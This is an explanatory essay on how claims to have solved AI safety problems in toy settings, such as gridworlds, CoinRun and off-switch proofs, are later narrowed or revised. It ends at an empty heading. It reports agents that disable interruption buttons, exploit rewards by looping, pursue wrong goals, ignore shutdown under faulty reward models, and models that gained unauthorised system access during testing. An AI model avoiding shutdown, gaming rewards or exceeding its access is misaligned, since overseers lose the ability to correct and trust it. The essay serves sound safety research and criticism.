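# How claims of solving an AI safety problem in simple settings get revised later

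## What it means to solve a safety problem in a simple setting

AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. Many of its results come from simple settings, which are restricted test beds, such as a formal model, a small game, a small network or a constructed scenario, that stand in for a harder problem. A researcher might prove that an idealised agent will let people switch it off, or train a small network to finish a game without breaking anything, and report that the problem is solved. Later work has revised many such claims. Some relied on an assumption that no real system meets, and others failed a harder test. A few claims have held up well. To judge a new one, a reader has to know what the researchers built, what they measured and how much of the original problem their setting included.

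### Basic terms

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent observes. The reward is the designer's attempt to express a goal in numbers. If the reward doesn't match that goal, the training algorithm still adjusts the agent to increase the reward, even when this leads to behavior the designer didn't want.

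Some of the later cases concern classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs of pandas or harmful requests. Others concern language models, which are networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further training, they answer questions, write software and act as agents.

All these systems learn from a limited range of situations, some common and some rare, called the training distribution. Researchers then measure them on a range of situations called the test distribution. When the two match, a good score shows that the system has learned more than the individual examples it trained on. But the score is only weak evidence of how the system will behave once the situations change, as they usually do when people put it to use. The system may then become less capable, or it may show goal misgeneralisation, in which an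 agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one intended.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

Often the real problem does not exist yet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) concerns a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems were available, so the paper used the analogy of a weaker model supervising a stronger one. It reports significant progress on that analogy and also lists places where the analogy may fail. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their errors, because they will have trained on a great deal of human text, and they might imitate those errors. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating their weak supervisors, so the experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be.

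Deception posed the same difficulty. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, acknowledged that there was almost no strong evidence of AI systems actively tricking their training process or their operators. It proposed deliberately building models that do this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to mice that medical researchers give diseases in order to test treatments before human trials. A model that deceives only after heavy and unrealistic steering proves that deception is possible, while deception that appears even though developers are actively trying to avoid it is evidence about how likely it is.

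Testing the real thing can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models being tested for hacking ability gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company then paused external tests of this kind on unreleased models and made a sealed environment without internet access the default. To study the behaviour further, its researchers put models into simulated scenarios where another language model made up the result of every action.

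Small training runs are also cheap enough to repeat a dozen times with one ingredient changed, while full-scale runs are too expensive for that. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether a model picks up a behaviour more broadly if its training data also state the reason for it. They taught a small language model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of those answers. When they added a sentence before each example saying "I always put my final answer in a box", the figure rose to 94.5%. Because runs were cheap, they could also try a neutral sentence that never mentions boxes, and that alone raised the figure to 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. A researcher who could afford only the first two runs would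 have credited the whole increase to the stated reason.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

The standard example of a simple setting for safety research is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small games from the AI company DeepMind that covers eight safety problems. Each game takes place on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent occupies one cell and can move left, right, up or down. In several of the games it earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

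The games test safety by using a second score. The agent learns from a reward function, *R*, but the researchers judge it by a performance function, *R*\*, which captures what they want it to do and which the agent never observes. When *R* and *R*\* differ, Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, because the reward leaves out something that matters. When the two are identical and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a change of surroundings, they call it a robustness problem.

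In one of the specification games, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the side and can still move it back. *R* counts only steps and the goal, while *R*\* also subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. In another game, a boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It is supposed to sail round the track, but it can earn just as many points by going back and forth over a single tile.

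The team trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on every game. Both pushed the box into the corner and moved back and forth on the arrow tile, earning high rewards but scoring badly on *R*\*. In the lava world, a robustness game, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test shifts the bridge by one cell. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points in the test and A2C −78.5, while any agent that reaches the goal quickly scores well above zero. Some agents ran into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

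Leike and colleagues describe the games as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves even here is unlikely to behave safely in the more complicated real world. But an algorithm can also fail at a toy problem for reasons unrelated to safety. A2C and Rainbow explore by making random moves, which works poorly on a grid, and they needed a good deal of tuning before they learned to earn the visible reward at all. An agent that does well on *R* and badly on the second score, *R*\*, has mastered the game and still done the wrong thing, so incompetence cannot be the explanation. This failure was unsurprising, as neither algorithm has any mechanism for noticing what its reward leaves out. The games showed that the standard methods of the time did not solve the problem on their own.

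Success would show much less. Leike and colleagues write that a test suite can only "point out the presence of a problem ...". They also say it would not be progress if an agent passed because its designers had looked at *R*\* and trained for it. Each *R*\* fits one game and need not carry over to other cases of the same problem. A penalty for boxes in corners, for example, does not define irreversible harm in general. The grids also leave out every difficulty that comes from complexity.

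Researchers still use the games, but the test has changed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave text versions of the same grids to four language models, including GPT-5-mini, without training them on the task. Leike and colleagues measured what an algorithm learns from a faulty reward, whereas a language model already has habits and knowledge that it acquired elsewhere. If one of these models passed, that would not show that anyone had fixed reinforcement learning.

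### The four parts of a claim

Any claim to have solved a safety problem has four parts: the problem it names, the setting, the test and the strength of the verb. Each can go beyond what the evidence supports, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers write, "Our penalty prevents AI agents from causing side effects," based on one experiment. They trained a small network to cross a room full of vases in a grid game and subtracted points whenever it moved an object. They then tested it on 500 new room layouts from the same generator. The agent broke a vase in 2% of them, compared with 40% for an agent trained without the penalty.

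The stated problem is side effects, meaning any changes an agent makes that nobody asked for. The experiment measured only broken vases, so an agent that broke none but blocked the only door would have had a perfect score.

The term "AI agents" covers everything from a thermostat controller to a language model with access to a company's files. But the setting contained only one small network and one game, which had one kind of fragile object and a room where only the agent moved.

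The test layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts, so the two distributions matched. Nobody arranged the vases to make the method fail.

The remaining problem is the verb "prevents", which allows no exceptions. There were ten, so "reduces" would have been accurate. A more accurate sentence might be: "In one grid game, a penalty for moving objects cut the share of layouts with a broken vase from 40% to 2%." This is still a good result, and readers can now see what was measured.

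Work on AI evaluation divides claims along similar lines. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence that AI systems might escape human control. For each claim, it examines construct validity (whether the evaluation measures the property in question) and external validity (whether the findings hold in other settings). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying the context and conditions to which a result applies.

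The conditions a result depends on are easily lost, even when the authors are careful. One of the gridworlds concerns the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that neither resists being switched off nor seeks it. A2C learned to press a button that disabled the interruptions, and Rainbow did not. Leike and colleagues add in the paper that Rainbow's good behaviour depended on a small change they had made to the program, which made it learn from the move it was forced to make after an interruption instead of the one it had chosen. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, the announcement by Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) for a general audience, reports that Rainbow "correctly goes directly to the goal" but doesn't mention the change.

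The word "solve" can also mislead. In a game about exploring an island safely, a robot has to reach a goal without touching the water, even while it is still learning. According to the paper, both algorithms "solve" this game, but they step into the water more than 100 times in the process. They learned to reach the goal but failed at the safety problem, which was to stay out of the water. The paper reports this in the same sentence, but someone who quoted only the first half would report a failure as a success.

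### The rule on claims

The scope of a claim is the range of systems, situations and conditions it is meant to cover. Overclaiming means stating a result more strongly or more broadly than the paper's own evidence supports. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a rule against it. Authors must attach a checklist to every submission, and the conference rejects papers without one before review. In the first item, authors state whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The claims should match the paper's proofs and experiments, including "how much the results can be expected to generalize", and important assumptions and limitations should appear beside them. Authors may mention a larger ambition as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not achieve it. The vase paper could therefore open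 with the dangers of careless AI agents, as long as it does not imply that the penalty has dealt with them.

Under a second item, authors should name their strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice and reflect on scope, for example if they tried the method on only a few datasets. Authors may fear that admitting limitations will get the paper rejected, but the guidelines state that reviewers have instructions not to penalise this. NeurIPS also asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether authors are honest about weaknesses as well as strengths. These rules rightly make authors responsible for stating the limits of their work. They don't provide a method for working out how far a result can be expected to generalise, which is usually the hard part for a safety problem in a simple setting.

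### Five outcomes

Later research can do several things to a claim. The vase experiment can illustrate each.

- *Narrowed*: later work shows that the claim holds only under an assumption readers had not noticed or had thought harmless. The penalty, say, works only because the game supplies a complete list of the objects in the room, and real rooms come without one.
- *Broken*: the claim fails in its own setting once someone tests it harder. A critic who knows how the penalty works rearranges the vases, in the same game, and the agent smashes one in most layouts.
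- *Reinterpreted*: other researchers can reproduce the result, but it does not mean what its authors said. The 2% comes out again. It turns out, however, that the agent has learned to keep close to the walls, where the generator never puts a vase, and takes no care around vases at all.
- *Not carried over*: the result holds in its own setting and fails in a harder one, such as a simulated kitchen.
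- *Upheld*: later and harder tests support the claim.

Whether one of these outcomes counts against the original paper depends on its wording. If the penalty fails in the kitchen, a sentence about "AI agents" was false from the start, while a sentence about one grid game remains true. Limiting the result to one game would not have made the broken claim true, because the critic who rearranged the vases never left that game. The paper would have needed to specify which layouts were tested.

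## Reading a claim against its own evidence: the CoinRun paper

In September 2023 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI, an Oxford start-up, published *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Their agent collected the coin in 71.70% of a video game's test levels, while a standard agent did so in 59.13%. How far these scores support the title depends on how the team calculated them and what help the agent received.

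### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts on the left, jumps over obstacles, avoids monsters and collects a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates an endless supply of new levels. The game was designed to be easy enough for the algorithms of the time to learn near-perfect play, given enough levels and training.

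In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the monsters and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin and picked it up only when it lay in their path. In training, running right and going for the coin had earned the same reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

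The reward was correct throughout, unlike in the boat gridworld, where the agent collected points by going back and forth over one tile. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from the exploitation of a badly chosen reward. An agent that breaks down in new surroundings isn't an example of goal misgeneralisation either, because it has lost its capabilities.

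Langosco and colleagues turn this last distinction into a formal test. They calculate how likely an agent's path would be under a policy pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions, and how likely it would be under a policy with no goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and the first probability is higher on average. In a small gridworld, the calculation gave a 99.99% chance that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the chance was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence from CoinRun comes from observing the agents' behaviour.

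The team also examined which wrong goal the agent had learned. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the same network had learned two different substitutes for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall.

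A little variety in training greatly reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the smallest share they tested above zero, goal generalisation was "greatly improved", and more random coins improved it further. The fault did not disappear completely at 2%, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later cited the experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) as showing that 2% "prevents" it. Shah, Varma and colleagues independently reproduced the failure at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and fixed it by spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level. A similar fault in a maze game was harder to fix, and agents that had learned to find cheese in one corner kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

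### The procedure and the scores

Aligned AI took on a harder version of the problem, in which the agent receives no reward on levels where the coin has moved. Its method is called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trains in the usual way, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explores 50 of the levels with a moved coin and no reward, called unlabelled test levels. The algorithm uses these to work out two candidate reward functions that fit the training data equally well, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looks at an image of a high-reward situation under each candidate and picks the correct one, which supplies one bit of information. The agent then trains further on test levels with the chosen reward function.

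A "prudent" version pursues both goals without involving the person. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two versions with a standard agent and a baseline that randomly alternates between moving right and jumping right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
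| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders had no way to rerun the experiment from the paper.

### The title and abstract, sentence by sentence

The title refers to "solving" goal misgeneralisation as a whole, but the experiment covers only one game, one kind of change (the position of one object) and two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues had already described other forms of the problem. In one of their games, an agent is rewarded for opening chests, which requires keys. After training where keys were scarce, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. The wrong goal in that game is a useful step towards the right one, and success at finding a misplaced coin is weak evidence about cases like this.

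In their first sentence, Armstrong and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation a key challenge in aligning powerful AI with human intentions and morality. The NeurIPS rules allow statements like this as motivation.

The second sentence is much more precise than the title because it limits what ACE can "solve" to "the CoinRun challenge". But the full method still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. A perfect score may be impossible, because a randomly placed coin can be harder to get than one at the end. None of the four agents was trained with ordinary rewards on levels with randomly placed coins, so the scores don't show how well a good player could do.

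The challenge had also changed. In the main experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents first met a misplaced coin during the test, whereas ACE had already explored and trained on levels of that kind. Langosco and colleagues also separated agents that died or got stuck from agents that ran past the coin to the end, while the ACE scores only count coins. "Solve" would be easier to defend if the remaining 28.3% came from an agent that always went for the coin but sometimes fell into lava, which is a problem of skill, than if the agent still ran past many coins, which is the original fault. Part of the improvement might also come from extra practice on the test levels, which could make an agent better at surviving whatever its goal.

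The third sentence is "It uses no new reward information in the new environment." The game gave no reward there, but the person who chose between the two images told the agent which reward function was correct, a question its training data had left open. The sentence is fully true only of the prudent version, which achieved half of the improvement over the standard agent (6.29 of 12.57 points).

Needing only a single bit of human help is impressive, but one bit is enough only when there are two candidate goals and one of them is right. Choosing among 1,000 candidates would take about ten yes-or-no answers. Drawing up the list may be harder. A person can't choose the intended goal if it isn't on the list, and the network that Langosco and colleagues examined had already produced a third candidate, the wall.

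In the last sentence, the CoinRun paper says that the result "points to" a way of making autonomous agents trustworthy, including in new and critical situations. The wording is cautious, but the claim is very broad, and the experiment included no critical situations. It is hard to name a finding that would contradict the claim, so a reader has very little to check.

The introduction goes further and states that goal misgeneralisation is solvable. One partial success in one game can't establish that. The conclusion is milder, and readers who want to cite the paper would do better to start with it and the table of scores.

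### How the improvement became four-fold

Armstrong and colleagues describe the improvement as more than four-fold, but this compares gains over a baseline, not total coins collected. They subtract the baseline's 55.50% because an agent that only moves right will run into many coins by accident. This leaves 3.63 percentage points for the standard agent and 16.20 for ACE, and 16.20 / 3.63 = 4.46.

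Subtracting accidental successes is reasonable, but the standard agent barely beat the baseline, so the calculation divides by a very small number. If the standard agent had scored one point lower, the same ACE result would have been a 6.2-fold improvement, and one point higher would have made it 3.5-fold.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Langosco and colleagues had used an "invisible coin", which measures how often an agent that plays competently but ignores the coin would touch it anyway. The baseline in the ACE paper plays much worse because it ignores monsters and lava. The standard agent may have scored 3.63 points above it just by staying alive longer, without pursuing the coin. With the same two scores, a baseline of 58% would have given a twelve-fold improvement, and a baseline of 50% would have given a 2.4-fold one.

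Without the subtraction, ACE collected 21% more coins than the standard agent and missed 31% fewer. All these figures correctly describe the same experiment. "From 59.13% to 71.70%" is the hardest to misread, because it also shows how often the agent still misses the coin.

### The version the public read

Aligned AI announced in a press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, that it was the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark, although Langosco and colleagues had set no pass mark. Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive, called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries". The release contains no scores. It describes ACE as working out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would", but does not mention that a human made that choice.

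The business magazine Fortune gave more detail. Its headline reported the company's claim to "a major breakthrough in AI safety", and Kahn (2023) rounded the scores to 59% and 72% and added the condition "if it holds up in real-world testing". But the article also omits that a person chose the objective. Kahn describes ACE as testing its two hypotheses against the new data until it finds the objective that fits. The new levels contained no reward, so ACE could not have learned from them which objective was intended. Armstrong mentioned at the time that the company also had methods for choosing without a person, but the 72% did not come from them. Kahn also describes the baseline as an agent "just performing random actions", but that agent always moved right, a sensible strategy in a game whose levels run from left to right.

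Gorman hoped that the method would help robots trained in simulation to handle unfamiliar cups and work safely around people. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE made good progress with only half of the 50 examples, and that the aim was to need none, so that a system would find the right objective the first time it met something new. Kahn connects this aim with a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, which he attributes to software that had learned to recognise crosswalks instead of people. A car can't encounter 50 similar accidents first, so the published result fell short of what a car would need in that situation. The company also had money at stake, as it had a patent pending and had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million.

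### After 2023

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or independent retest of the CoinRun result, so the claim has not yet had any of the five outcomes that later research can produce. Other groups did not have the algorithm, so three years without a refutation does not confirm the result. The lack of a refutation would be mildly encouraging if they had been able to run the algorithm and had tried to make it fail.

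The company did publish a version of its method two years later, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out a loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, for classifiers of images and text. If every waterbird in the training photographs appears over water and every landbird over land, a classifier could learn to recognise either the bird or the background. ACE trains two classifiers on these photographs, then shows them, say, 1,000 new ones without labels. The designers set a minimum for how often bird and background will conflict in the new photographs, such as 10%. The algorithm picks the 50 photographs on which the first classifier leans most towards "landbird" and the second towards "waterbird", and another 50 with the roles reversed. It then trains the two classifiers to disagree more confidently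 on those 100, and repeats the selection as they change. Ideally, one classifier ends up recognising birds and the other backgrounds.

Somebody still has to choose between them, for example by labelling a few photographs. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that when two features coincide perfectly in training, the correct generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified". The person in the CoinRun experiment supplied this missing information.

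The 2025 paper also compares ACE with rival methods, including DivDis, from Lee and colleagues' *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which likewise finds several hypotheses that fit the training data and then uses extra information to select one. The CoinRun paper cites DivDis but doesn't compare ACE with it. In the 2025 experiments, ACE did better than its rivals when the assumed minimum was correct and fairly close to the true rate of conflict, but did poorly when the minimum was too high. On a bird data set in which some training photographs already broke the pattern, ACE's average accuracy was 92.8%, against 91.0% for DivDis and 84.7% for ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues say that their rule for setting the minimum is somewhat ad hoc, and that the classifiers may learn to disagree about irrelevant features. The last sentence of their abstract mentions both "significant progress" and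 "important limitations", which is far more careful wording. But the paper tests no game-playing agent and doesn't cite the CoinRun paper, so it doesn't change the evidence for the 2023 claim.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent goal misgeneralisation by changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximises average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. They instead train the agent to minimise regret, which is the reward that the best possible policy would earn on a level minus what the agent earns. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores misplaced coins, the adversary supplies more levels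 with misplaced coins. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable, its reward is within the same tolerance of the best possible on any mixture of the levels that the adversary can use.

The experiments were less clear-cut. In a maze with cheese usually in one corner, ordinary training needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The strongest combination worked at every nonzero share of such levels that the team tried, down to 0.001%, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. The same method did worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests when it used a more realistic estimate of that score.

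This work doesn't test ACE's claim, because it assumes a correct reward on the informative levels, which ACE didn't have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not cite the CoinRun paper. They write in their abstract that current methods fail to find the ideal policy in some cases, and they still call goal misgeneralisation a "critical, open problem".

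## Checking the assumptions of a proof: agents that accept shutdown

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion holds whenever certain conditions hold. If the proof is correct, no later experiment can refute it. But readers often remember the conclusion without its conditions, and they have to narrow their claim once someone points out a condition that real systems don't meet. A reader can check such a claim in advance by listing its conditions, including those hidden in the set-up, then dropping them one at a time and working out whether the conclusion still follows.

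Proofs about corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, have gone through this process several times. An agent can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked for an agent that shuts down when people press a shutdown button, doesn't stop them from pressing it, doesn't press it itself, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Their attempts met only some of these requirements.

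### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore at most 0.5, and a robot that learns from experience will stay inside and sort. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the robot has learned from the interruptions to avoid the more important job. In other settings, an agent might learn to disable its off button.

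In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving". An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best without interruptions, so it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

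- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action available in the next situation)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot goes outside and a person forces it to stop. Sarsa treats the stop as a consequence of going outside, so its estimate for going outside falls. Q-learning uses the best move the robot could have made, so the forced stop doesn't lower its estimate for going outside. Unlike Sarsa, which is on-policy, Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the value of one policy while following another.

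Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa fails using an example with two situations and γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first situation and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total. It can also move on and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, but in the second situation a person may force it to make a move that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values moving on at 2. A modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this by updating its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one when a person interrupts the agent. Results in the gridworld with a shutdown button were similar. A2C, which is on-policy like Sarsa, learned to disable the interruptions, while Rainbow, which is off-policy like Q-learning, did not.

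The proof for Q-learning assumes that there are a finite number of situations and that the agent can get from any of them to any other, which rules out a robot that can permanently break itself. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often and that the designers gave it a correct reward function. The guarantee applies only after unlimited learning.

The proof also makes a less obvious assumption, that the button sometimes fails. If every press worked, the agent might never explore some situations enough to learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a press fail with a probability that shrinks towards zero. They prove that a probability of *c* / √*n* is sufficient, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited a situation and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, a press still has a one in ten chance of failing after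 100 visits. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer, but even rare failures may be unacceptable to someone trying to stop a robot at the edge of a cliff.

### What the theorem left out

Some journalists treated the paper as a general solution to AI systems resisting shutdown. An entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, attributes this reading to "uninformed media coverage". The announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, had described interruptibility more cautiously, as an attempt to formalise "one piece" of corrigibility.

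But the journalists had some excuse, because Orseau and Armstrong offer a counter-example to the worry that a "superintelligent" agent may resist shutdown. It is an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but they prove that a version of it is safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its average shortfall shrinks to zero over time.

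According to Arbital, the method only changes what an agent learns after an actual interruption. It doesn't cover an agent that has never been switched off but foresees an interruption and realises it must keep running to get what it wants. An agent clever enough to know about the interruption code would also have no reason to keep it.

This objection doesn't refute any of the paper's theorems. Orseau and Armstrong show how to stop interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. But an agent that plans around its operators can also get information by predicting what they will do. The result therefore doesn't settle the worry about superintelligence, which was that a highly capable planner might not accept shutdown.

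Groups of agents add a difficulty because one agent can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gave sufficient conditions for safe interruptibility when agents observe each other's actions, and showed that these conditions are not enough when agents learn independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

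### Why an uncertain robot waits

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone, instead of hiding interruptions from the learning process. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that person, but it doesn't know exactly what the person wants.

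The robot is considering an action whose utility *U* is known to the person but not to the robot. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Neither of the other options can yield more, and waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative.

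Suppose the robot believes there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person blocks the action if it would be harmful. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving its off switch alone, even if it isn't programmed to obey.

The argument works only because the person's decision carries information about *U*. If the robot were switched off at random, it would learn nothing about *U* from being off, and waiting could never beat the better of its other two options.

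### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption of a perfectly rational person in the same paper. One of their examples is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They modelled people who make more mistakes when less is at stake, and robots whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

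Δ = σ² × (how strongly the person's approval responds to *U*) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The robot waits when Δ is positive. More uncertainty therefore favours waiting, while a less reliable person or a stronger expectation about *U* favours acting alone or switching off.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped these special assumptions and let the robot hold any belief and the person make any pattern of errors. They found that five numbers determine the robot's best choice: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how likely the person is to decide correctly in each case.

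In the example above, if a person decides correctly with probability *p* in both cases, waiting is worth 8*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 4. This is more than 4, the value of acting at once, only if *p* is above two thirds. If the robot then learns more and becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10, the person has to be right more than 98% of the time for waiting to be better. As the robot becomes more confident, it does better by acting at once than by letting even a fairly reliable person decide whether to switch it off. This may be acceptable if the robot's confidence is justified, but the theorem can't establish that it is.

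More recent work supports the importance of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a version where the person first communicates preferences to the robot. It proves that, if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only when it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot made as uncertain as possible would be too hesitant to be useful.

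### A wrong model of what people want

The original theorem also assumes that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when this assumption is false. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader family of games in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows.

In Carey's example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The programmers give the AI this reward function with 90% probability. Otherwise, they make a sign error, and the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

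The faulty AI is still uncertain about θ, but it ignores the person's advice because the risky action looks better to it than the safe one for either value of θ. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which gives a payoff of −50 and contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if all the other cases gave the maximum payoff of 2, together they would contribute only 1.9. The person therefore can't expect to gain from using this AI, whatever instructions they give.

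Adding an off switch doesn't change the result, because the faulty AI ignores it too. Carey then tried a series of repairs. In one, the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown command, so the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it takes the risky one. This yields 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the place where the button works, the faulty version avoids it and the losses return.

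A large reward for shutting down leads the AI to shut itself down even when it is working correctly. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, Armstrong's idea of giving the AI exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have expected from continuing. This worked when avoiding the button was slightly worse for the AI, but failed when avoiding it was slightly better, such as when the AI gained spare parts by dismantling the button.

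Adam Gleave, who co-wrote later work on the off-switch game, has pointed out that any method can fail if its programmers make a mistake. But people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. A proof that the AI will accept shutdown if its model of human preferences is correct doesn't cover those cases. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

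In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt later separated the conditions for safe shutdown more precisely. Obedience means the AI shuts down when told to. Vigilance means the person gives the order whenever they expect the AI's action to be worse than shutdown. Caution means shutting down is not harmful on average. Together, these conditions guarantee the person doesn't lose on average from using the AI. Indifference methods deal mainly with obedience. An AI that doesn't care whether it is on or off has no particular reason to keep the person well informed, and a misinformed person may not press the button when they should.

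### Repeated and costly questions

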